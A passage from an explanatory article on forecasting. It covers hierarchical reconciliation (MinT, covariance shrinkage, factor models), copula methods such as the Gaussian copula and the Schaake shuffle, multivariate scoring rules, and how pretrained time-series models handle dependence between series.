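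For the retailer, each gᵢ is 1/1,000, so every product forecast goes up by 0.72 units and the total becomes 50,728. The error variance of each product forecast falls by about 0.6%, from 99.99 to 99.42, because the total contains information about f that no single product does. The error variance of the total is 52% lower than that of the sum of the original product forecasts.

*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that MinT is always an average of several forecasts of the same series, with the best possible weights. For an umbrella, one forecast comes from the umbrella's own sales. Another is the forecast of the company total minus the forecasts of the other 999 products. The second is very inaccurate, with an error standard deviation of about 750 units, but giving it a weight of 0.1% improves the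 result.

### What the covariance matrix does in MinT

This assumes that the retailer knows W. The table shows how using a simplified W affects the total. "Weight" is the reconciled total's weight on the direct forecast, and the rest goes to the sum of the product forecasts.

| W used | Weight | Error variance of the total |
|---|---|---|
| True matrix | 1.00 | 517,000 |
| True variances, all covariances halved | 0.56 | 625,000 |
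| True variances, covariances set to zero | 0.16 | 917,000 |
| Equal variances, covariances set to zero | 0.999 | 517,000 |
| None (product forecasts added up) | 0 | 1,086,000 |

Setting the covariances to zero makes the sum of the product forecasts look far more accurate than it is, so MinT gives it too much weight. The version with equal variances gets nearly the best total, but only because it assumes that the total is no harder to forecast than a single product. That assumption overstates the accuracy of the direct forecast and happens to give it the right weight.

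Forecasters can't avoid this problem by calculating W directly from past errors. Inverting such a matrix can become unreliable as the number of series grows and their errors become strongly correlated, according to *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026). The standard compromise is shrinkage, which keeps the estimated variances and moves all the covariances partway to zero. This makes the inverse more stable but also removes part of the shared error, as in the second row of the table.

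Li and colleagues instead propose shrinking the matrix towards one with a single common factor. This would suit the data in the thousand-product example far better, because the covariances of 1 would remain after shrinkage. They tested their method on electricity generation and labour force data and report that it is competitive with existing methods and can improve accuracy. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), which describes a free software toolbox for reconciliation, lists the matrices now in use, including several types based on shrinkage and some that account for correlation over time.

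An estimated W also makes the adjustments uncertain. Møller, Nystrup and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification*, rewrite reconciliation as a regression, which gives every weight a standard error. There are m(n − m) weights, where n is the number of all series and m the number of detailed ones. The Australian tourism data have 525 series, 304 of them detailed, so there are 67,184 weights, which most studies estimate from 96 months of data. In simulations, allowing for the uncertainty of the weights consistently improved the probability forecasts. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) addresses the same problem by treating the matrix itself as uncertain.

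### Why shared errors survive reconciliation

Reconciliation does little to reduce errors that all the forecasts share. If next week's surprise in f adds 600 units to sales, both the direct forecast and the sum of the product forecasts will be 600 units too low. This creates no gap between them, so MinT has nothing to correct. Combining the two can reduce only the errors they don't share, as with an average of economists' forecasts.

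Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves that with the true W, MinT never increases the expected squared error of any series. In one simulation, she summed four series into two pairs and the pairs into a total, and varied the correlation between the shocks within each pair from −0.8 to 0.8. On the data used to fit the models, the gains from every reconciliation method shrank as the correlation rose.

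In a larger simulation, she used 36 series in six groups and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 100 periods of data each. One version had no negative correlations. In the other, she switched the sign of some covariances. The table shows how much MinT with shrinkage lowered the squared error of forecasts for the next period.

| | No negative correlations | Mixed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 28.0% | 62.5% |
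| Six groups | −0.9% | 13.6% |
| 36 detailed series | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| All 43 series | 17.3% | 35.0% |

The detailed series gain about the same in both versions, but the total gains much less when no correlation is negative. When the correlations have mixed signs, the errors in the detailed forecasts largely cancel, so the sum of those forecasts is a good second forecast of the total. Adding them up cut the total's squared error by 46.5% with mixed signs and by 18.2% with no negative correlations.

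Wickramasuriya also tested a more flexible method that doesn't require the adjustments to be unbiased. In theory it is at least as accurate as MinT. But with 100 periods of data and no negative correlations, its squared error was 9.2% higher than with no reconciliation, probably because it has more weights to estimate.

### Artificial totals

A forecaster can also use reconciliation when nobody needs a total. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) adds artificial series, such as principal components, forecasts them along with the real ones, and reconciles the results. For two products, the artificial series could be half their sum and half their difference. Adding the forecasts of these two series gives a second forecast of the first product, which the forecaster can average with the original.

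They prove that, if W is known, each extra component lowers the error variance of the original series or leaves it unchanged. If the errors were all uncorrelated and equally large, using as many components as there are series would halve the variance. Real errors are rarely like that, and every added component makes W harder to estimate. Principal components still reduced forecast errors substantially on Australian tourism and American economic data. For the thousand products, the first component would be close to the average product, so FLAP would mean forecasting the total and using it to improve the product forecasts.

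### A test on Australian tourism

Hollyman and colleagues tested their factor model on monthly tourism data, in which each detailed series covers trips to one region for one purpose. They started with a simple model that has the same settings for every series and fitted the 12 factors to its errors. They then used the separate forecasts for each level, such as states or regions, to revise all the detailed series, in proportion to how accurate such forecasts had been. This gave one complete set of forecasts per level, and they took a weighted average of these sets. They repeated the whole calculation from 131 starting months, each time using the previous 96 months of data.

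The table shows their out-of-sample R² for forecasts one month ahead. R² here is the percentage reduction in squared error compared with predicting the past average for that month of the year.

| | Separate forecasts | MinT, equal variances | MinT, shrinkage | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 53.4 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 55.0 |
| States | 27.5 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Zones | 12.0 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
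| Regions | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 13.9 |
| Australia, by purpose | 39.8 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.2 |
| Regions, by purpose | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 9.7 |

The factor model has the best point forecasts at most levels, and its lead is largest for the regions. For national travel by purpose, it does worse than the separate forecasts.

These figures don't measure how well the models describe uncertainty. Hollyman and colleagues measured that with the energy score, which compares random draws from a forecast distribution with the outcome and with each other. Lower scores are better. Over the whole collection of series, the factor model scored best and MinT with shrinkage came second. But for the national total, MinT with shrinkage scored better by 2.7% one month ahead and by 2.4% on average over the first 12 months.

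Hollyman and colleagues consider the separate scores for each level to be of limited relevance, because those scores don't measure how series at different levels move together. That is a fair point about the states or regions, but a forecaster who cares about the national total would look at the score for that total. The factor model's point forecasts for the total were better than MinT's, so its weakness is probably the spread of its distribution, which a factor model should get right. The differences are small and come from one data set.

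The weights on the different levels also showed which forecasts were worth making. Forecasts for each state and purpose were among the most useful throughout. The weight on the national forecast started slightly below zero and ended above 25%. Forecasts for the most detailed series take the most time to produce but consistently got low weights, so a company in the same position might skip them.

The results in the 2024 paper favour factor models more clearly. Hollyman and colleagues replaced the hidden factors with observed totals, such as national and state travel, and let the loadings change over time. They judged the forecast distributions by the log score, which rewards forecasts that gave a high probability to what happened. Every version of their factor model scored notably better than the MinT methods, and its point forecasts were about as accurate.

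In one comparison, two bottom-up forecasts had identical point forecasts, but one treated the errors of the detailed series as independent and the other used a shrinkage estimate of their covariance matrix. Including the covariances significantly improved the probability forecasts of the totals.

The worst probability forecasts came from MinT with equal variances and no covariances, even though its point forecasts were reasonable. Hollyman and colleagues call its variances "wildly inaccurate" and warn against using such a simplified matrix to measure uncertainty. In the thousand-product example, with equal variances of 100, the formula gives the reconciled total a standard deviation of 10 units, the same as for a single product, but the true figure is 719.

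## Building a joint forecast from separate forecasts

Many companies use software they can't change to produce a marginal forecast for every product, each with its own shape. To find the uncertainty of the total, they have to combine these into a joint forecast. They can do this without altering the marginal forecasts, because every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a separate description of how the series move together.

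### The same forecasts, different totals

The two umbrella shops from earlier each have normally distributed sales next week, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The supplier can deliver at most 230 umbrellas, and the owner wants to know the chance of needing more. If the shops' sales are jointly normal, this chance depends on their correlation, which affects the spread of the total.

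| Correlation | Chance of needing more than 230 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 6.7% |

The marginal forecasts are the same in every row, so improving them would not answer the owner's question. Without joint normality, even knowing the correlation isn't enough, because two pairs of series can have the same marginals and correlation but differ in how often both have large forecast errors at the same time.

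### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

Sales of different products have different units and distributions, so it helps to put them on a common scale. A marginal forecast can do this because it gives the probability of a result at or below any outcome. In the example above, selling 110 umbrellas corresponds to 0.84. If the forecast is right, the probabilities for the actual outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, whatever the product.

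A copula is a joint distribution of quantities that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It describes which probabilities tend to occur together and contains no information about any single series. Sklar's theorem, published in 1959, states that for every joint distribution F with marginals F₁, …, F_L there is a copula C such that

F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L))

The left-hand side is the chance that every series ends at or below its own level y. If the marginals are continuous, the copula is unique. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, point out that, in practice, a forecaster can correct each marginal forecast separately and still join them with any kind of dependence.

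For example, each shop has a 0.84 chance of selling at most 110 umbrellas. If the shops are independent, the copula multiplies the probabilities, and the chance that both sell at most 110 is 0.71. If they are perfectly correlated, the copula takes the smaller probability, and the chance is 0.84. A retailer who adds variances is using the independent copula, and one who adds quantiles is using the perfectly correlated one. Most real products need a copula between these two.

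### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The most common choice takes its dependence from the normal distribution. To forecast a total with it:

1. Estimate the correlations. For each past week, find the probability that each product's forecast gave to sales at or below the actual level. Convert it to the point on the standard normal curve with that probability below it, so that 0.80 becomes 0.84. Then calculate the correlations between the products' converted values.
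2. Draw one standard normal number for each product, with these correlations between them.
3. Convert each number back to a probability.
4. Read off each product's forecast quantile at that probability.
5. Add up the quantiles to get one possible total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals gives a 95% interval.

Suppose a shop sells umbrellas, with the normal forecast above, and raincoats, whose forecast is an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, which has many low values and a few high ones. The correlation from step 1 is 0.5. A computer draws two independent normal numbers, 1.2 and 0.3. It keeps the first for umbrellas and uses 0.5 × 1.2 + √0.75 × 0.3 = 0.86 for raincoats. The probabilities of drawing a lower number than these are 0.885 and 0.805, which correspond to 112 umbrellas and 33 raincoats in the two forecasts, so the first simulated total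 is 145 items.

Only the numbers in step 2 are normal, and the marginal forecasts keep their own shapes. Vasicek's loan model is a Gaussian copula in which every marginal forecast has two outcomes, default or no default. A factor model can supply the correlations when there are too many products to estimate them pair by pair. For the thousand products, step 2 computes 0.1 × f + 0.995 × eᵢ, where f and eᵢ are independent standard normal draws.

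### The Schaake shuffle

The Schaake shuffle skips the correlations and copies the pattern of past outcomes. Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced it in 2004 for forecasts of rain and temperature at many places. It works with ranks:

1. Choose M past dates and rank each series' outcomes on those dates from 1 to M.
2. Take M values from each marginal forecast, for example evenly spaced quantiles, and sort them.
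3. For each past date, give every series the forecast value that has the same rank as its outcome on that date.
4. Add up the values for each date to get M possible totals.

Here is an example with five past weeks. The forecast for shop A gives the values 95, 105, 110, 115 and 125, and the forecast for shop B gives 80, 86, 90, 94 and 100.

| Past week | Sales, A (rank) | Sales, B (rank) | Forecast value, A | Forecast value, B | Total |
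|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 (2) | 70 (1) | 105 | 80 | 185 |
| 2 | 118 (5) | 96 (5) | 125 | 100 | 225 |
| 3 | 101 (3) | 81 (3) | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| 4 | 85 (1) | 74 (2) | 95 | 86 | 181 |
| 5 | 109 (4) | 88 (4) | 115 | 94 | 209 |

The totals have a standard deviation of 16.1, compared with 12.1 if the shops were independent. Each shop's five forecast values are the same as before, only in a different order.

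The shuffle handles thousands of series as easily as two, because it keeps all the ranks from one week together. In a week when f was high, slightly more of the thousand products than usual have high ranks. This carries over to the simulated total, so the retailer doesn't need to estimate half a million correlations. If sales have a trend, the retailer should use past forecast errors instead of sales, as with a factor model.

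The main limitation, according to Schefzik and colleagues, is that the pattern comes from the past and does not reflect current conditions. For instance, storms and calm weather produce different patterns. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) describes newer versions that choose past dates on which the forecasts resembled today's, or on which the outcomes best fit today's marginal forecasts.

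Weather services run their computer models many times from slightly different starting conditions. Ensemble copula coupling, which Schefzik and colleagues propose, takes the ranks from these runs instead of from past dates. It needs only ranks, so it works even for a forecast of five weather variables at 250,000 grid points, ten heights and 72 future times, or 900 million numbers in total.

### Tail dependence

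Two series have tail dependence if the chance that one has an extreme outcome when the other does doesn't shrink to zero as the outcomes get more extreme. Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, it does shrink to zero. At a correlation of 0.5, if one series is in its worst 5% of weeks, the other has a 24% chance of being in its own worst 5%. The chance is 13% for the worst 1% and 5% for the worst 0.1%.

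Suppose the two umbrella shops have independent sales in normal weeks, but their shared depot fails one week in a hundred and then neither sells anything. Their sales have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of the depot. A Gaussian copula with that correlation predicts that both shops will sell nothing about once in 770 weeks, when it actually happens once in 100. Using the correlation from step 1 of the procedure makes the prediction even worse. On the normal scale, a week without sales is only 2.3 standard deviations below average, so the estimated correlation is about 0.06, and the copula predicts that both shops will sell nothing only once in nearly 7,000 weeks.

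A large total can have the same problem even if no single product ever has extreme sales. In the thousand-product example, let f be +0.10 in 99 weeks out of 100 and −9.95 in the other, when dockers strike. The variance of f is still 1 and the correlation between products 0.01. In the strike week, a product typically sells 10 fewer units than forecast, which is an ordinary miss, but total sales fall about 9,950 units short, or 20%. A Gaussian copula with the right correlation gives the total a standard deviation of 1,048, so a shortfall that large would be 9.5 standard deviations and practically impossible.

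Other copulas allow for joint extremes, but fitting them requires data on extremes. The Schaake shuffle reproduces a strike only if one of its past weeks contains one. If each week independently has a 1% chance of a strike, 100 past weeks have a 37% chance of containing none. For such rare events, a company may do better to add the scenario by hand.

### Pretrained models and their marginal forecasts

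Pretrained time-series models, also called time-series foundation models, make this problem more common. They are large neural networks trained on huge collections of series, such as electricity use, road traffic and web visits. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3 are leading examples.

The 2025 survey *Foundation Model Forecasts* found that two-thirds of the published models produce only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each future date, with a shape the developer fixed in advance. Such forecasts can't directly answer questions about several dates together, such as the chance that a portfolio loses more than 5% over five days. The survey proves that making the forecasts more accurate can't fix this, because infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals but give different answers. For example, if a forecast puts the chance of rain at 50% on each of two days,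 the chance of at least one wet day could be from 50% to 100%.

A model that produces sample paths, meaning complete simulated futures, avoids the problem. A user can total each path and look at the spread of the totals, or reduce the paths to quantiles for single dates. Going from quantiles to paths requires an assumption about how the dates depend on each other.

The leading models still leave users to build the joint forecast themselves. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 can take the histories of several related series as input, but they return quantiles for each series and date separately. Even when a model uses one series to improve the forecast of another, its output does not show how their remaining errors move together.

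### Two scores for joint forecasts

To test whether adding dependence helps, researchers need to score the joint forecast as a whole. The two usual scores compare a set of simulated futures with the actual outcome, and lower is better for both.

The Energy Score treats each future as a point with one coordinate for each number being forecast. The score is the average distance from the simulated futures to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two simulated futures. Without the second term, a forecaster would score best by putting every simulated future at the same central point. For a single number, such as a total, the Energy Score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

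For each pair of series i and j, the Variogram Score takes the square root of the absolute gap between their outcomes, |yᵢ − yⱼ|^½, and subtracts the average of the same quantity over the simulated futures. It then squares each difference and adds up the results.

Either score can be nearly insensitive to an error that makes the forecast of a total badly wrong. Suppose the retailer with a thousand products replaces a joint forecast that treats them as independent with the correct one, and all errors are normally distributed. The standard deviation of its forecast total rises from 316 to the correct 1,048, and the CRPS of the total improves by 15%, but the Energy Score and the Variogram Score each improve by less than 0.01%.

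The Energy Score hardly changes because its distances depend on a thousand squared gaps, and f supplies only 1% of each. The Variogram Score misses f because f raises both products in a pair by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that the Variogram Score also cannot detect a bias that all the series share.

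Researchers disagree about which score is better at detecting wrong correlations. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) prefers the Variogram Score, citing earlier work that found the Energy Score insensitive. But when *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) simulated unrelated series, the Energy Score clearly detected forecasts that assumed a correlation of 0.4 or more, while the Variogram Score did so only from 0.6. Both thresholds are far above the correlation of 0.01 among the thousand products, so anyone who cares about a total should score the total itself.

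### Adding dependence to pretrained models

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much simple copulas add to pretrained models. The tests used Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 tasks with 3 to 28 series each, including weather, Covid-19 cases and economic data. For every series and date, the researchers took up to 100 evenly spaced quantiles from the model's forecast. Each method received the same values and could change only how they were grouped into simulated futures, so any difference in score came from the dependence the method imposed.

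The test compared independent pairing with three Gaussian copulas and a version of the Schaake shuffle. One copula used the past correlations between series, another used a correlation over time that fades as dates get further apart, and the third combined the two. The table shows the improvement over independent pairing with 100 simulated futures. The last column is the CRPS of the average over all series and dates, after rescaling each series. This average is the closest thing in the test to a total.

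| Dependence added | Variogram Score, across series | Variogram Score, over time | Energy Score | Score of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across series | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| Over time | 0.0% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Both | 4.7% | 21.6% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Schaake shuffle | 3.9% | 20.1% | 1.8% | 5.8% |

Correlation across series improved the cross-series score by about 5% but left the Energy Score almost unchanged. Its effect on the overall average was also modest, partly because small correlations add up to little across a handful of series. The version with both kinds of correlation beat independence on the cross-series score in 11 of the 14 tasks.

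The figures for the overall average are harder to interpret. Adding correlation across series to correlation over time reduced the gain from 10.3% to 6.6%, but these are averages of percentages, and the average of the raw scores slightly favours the version with both. Choi and colleagues estimated the correlations from the series' past values, not from past forecast errors. The two sets of correlations can differ a lot, which may explain why adding correlation across series didn't clearly help.

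Each pair's own correlation mattered. When Choi and colleagues gave every pair the same average correlation, or assigned the real correlations to the wrong pairs, the cross-series score was worse on 12 of the 14 tasks. The copulas also helped when the models had already seen the histories of all the series, so better marginal forecasts don't remove the need for a joint one.

### Recovering a hidden factor

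*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (November 2026) tests whether pretrained models can work out a common factor from the series it affects. Choi, Jang and colleagues simulated a hidden state that keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, and had the models forecast a series made of this state plus noise. The models could also see up to 16 other series, each with its own persistent noise and a correlation of 0.75 with the hidden state.

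The baseline is a state-space model fitted to the same 512 past steps. This statistical model infers a hidden quantity from noisy observations and updates its estimate at every step. The table shows the average absolute error over the next eight steps.

| Model | Own past only | With 1 noisy series | With 16 noisy series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.773 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.759 |
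| TiRex-2 | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| t₀ | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| Fitted state-space model | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.740 |
| Best possible | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.736 |

The state-space model beat all five pretrained models in every condition and came close to the best possible forecast. TimesFM-3's error fell almost as much as the state-space model's when the number of series went from 1 to 16. The other four improved much less. Chronos-2's error rose when the number of series went from 4 to 16, and also when the extra series were exact copies of one another.

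The comparison favours the state-space model because the simulated data came from the kind of process it assumes. With real data, nobody knows the right form. But the state-space model estimated all its parameters from 512 steps, so the pretrained models could have used the information in those steps too.

Part of the difficulty is combining the series. Chronos-2's error fell to 0.760 when its input was the past of the hidden state itself instead of the 16 noisy series. A retailer's products are much less informative, with a correlation of only 0.1 with f, so adding total sales as an input would probably help.

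Forecasting f first and then treating the forecast as fact is risky. Choi and colleagues tested this on real data with a model's own forecasts of wind speed, temperature and customer numbers. When TimesFM-3 forecast wind power directly, its 80% intervals covered 72% of outcomes. When it was given its own central forecast of wind speed as if it were known, coverage fell to 26%. Giving it 100 possible paths for wind speed, drawn with a Gaussian copula, and combining the results brought coverage back to 73%. All five models lost coverage on all three data sets when they relied on a single path.

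### Models that sample whole futures

A pretrained model can also produce paths by simulating one step, adding it to the history and forecasting the next step. This is slow, and errors accumulate. In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues instead run the model once and join its marginal forecasts over time with a copula. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster and gives better paths.

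A newer approach trains a model to generate joint futures directly. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a random number for every series and future date. A neural network then shifts all the numbers together until they form a plausible future. It learns these shifts from recorded series, so it can learn how series and dates move together without a separate copula. The smaller of its two versions produces 32 futures in about 50 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

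Yao and colleagues compared PathFM with other models on 94 tasks, using six scores for the path of each series, including the CRPS of the series' total over the forecast period. For models that produce only quantiles, they tried several kinds of copula and reported the best. The table shows skill relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season, where higher is better.

| Model | All six scores | Total over time |
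|---|---|---|
| PathFM, larger version | 0.546 | 0.548 |
| TimesFM-3 with copula | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Chronos-2 with copula | 0.527 | 0.538 |

PathFM's overall lead over TimesFM-3 with a copula is not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 did better on totals. Yao and colleagues used a very simple copula, with one correlation between neighbouring dates estimated from each series' history. TimesFM-3 did much worse without it, scoring 0.492 overall with independent dates and 0.474 with perfectly correlated dates.

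Learned dependence has a clearer advantage when there is little history. With only 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 with a copula scored 0.403, a significant difference. The dependence PathFM learns is also better than the simple copula when both use PathFM's marginal forecasts. Yao and colleagues kept the values PathFM had sampled for each date and changed only how they grouped those values into paths. The overall score fell from 0.552 to 0.532 with the copula and to 0.467 with independent dates.

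There is less evidence on totals across series. On 35 tasks with several series, PathFM had the best cross-series Variogram Score, 0.1407, but TimesFM-3 with a copula was almost the same, at 0.1415. That score doesn't detect a shock that affects every series equally, and Yao and colleagues did not score totals across series. A retailer with a thousand products would have to test these methods on its own past totals, where an error in the shared part is easy to see.
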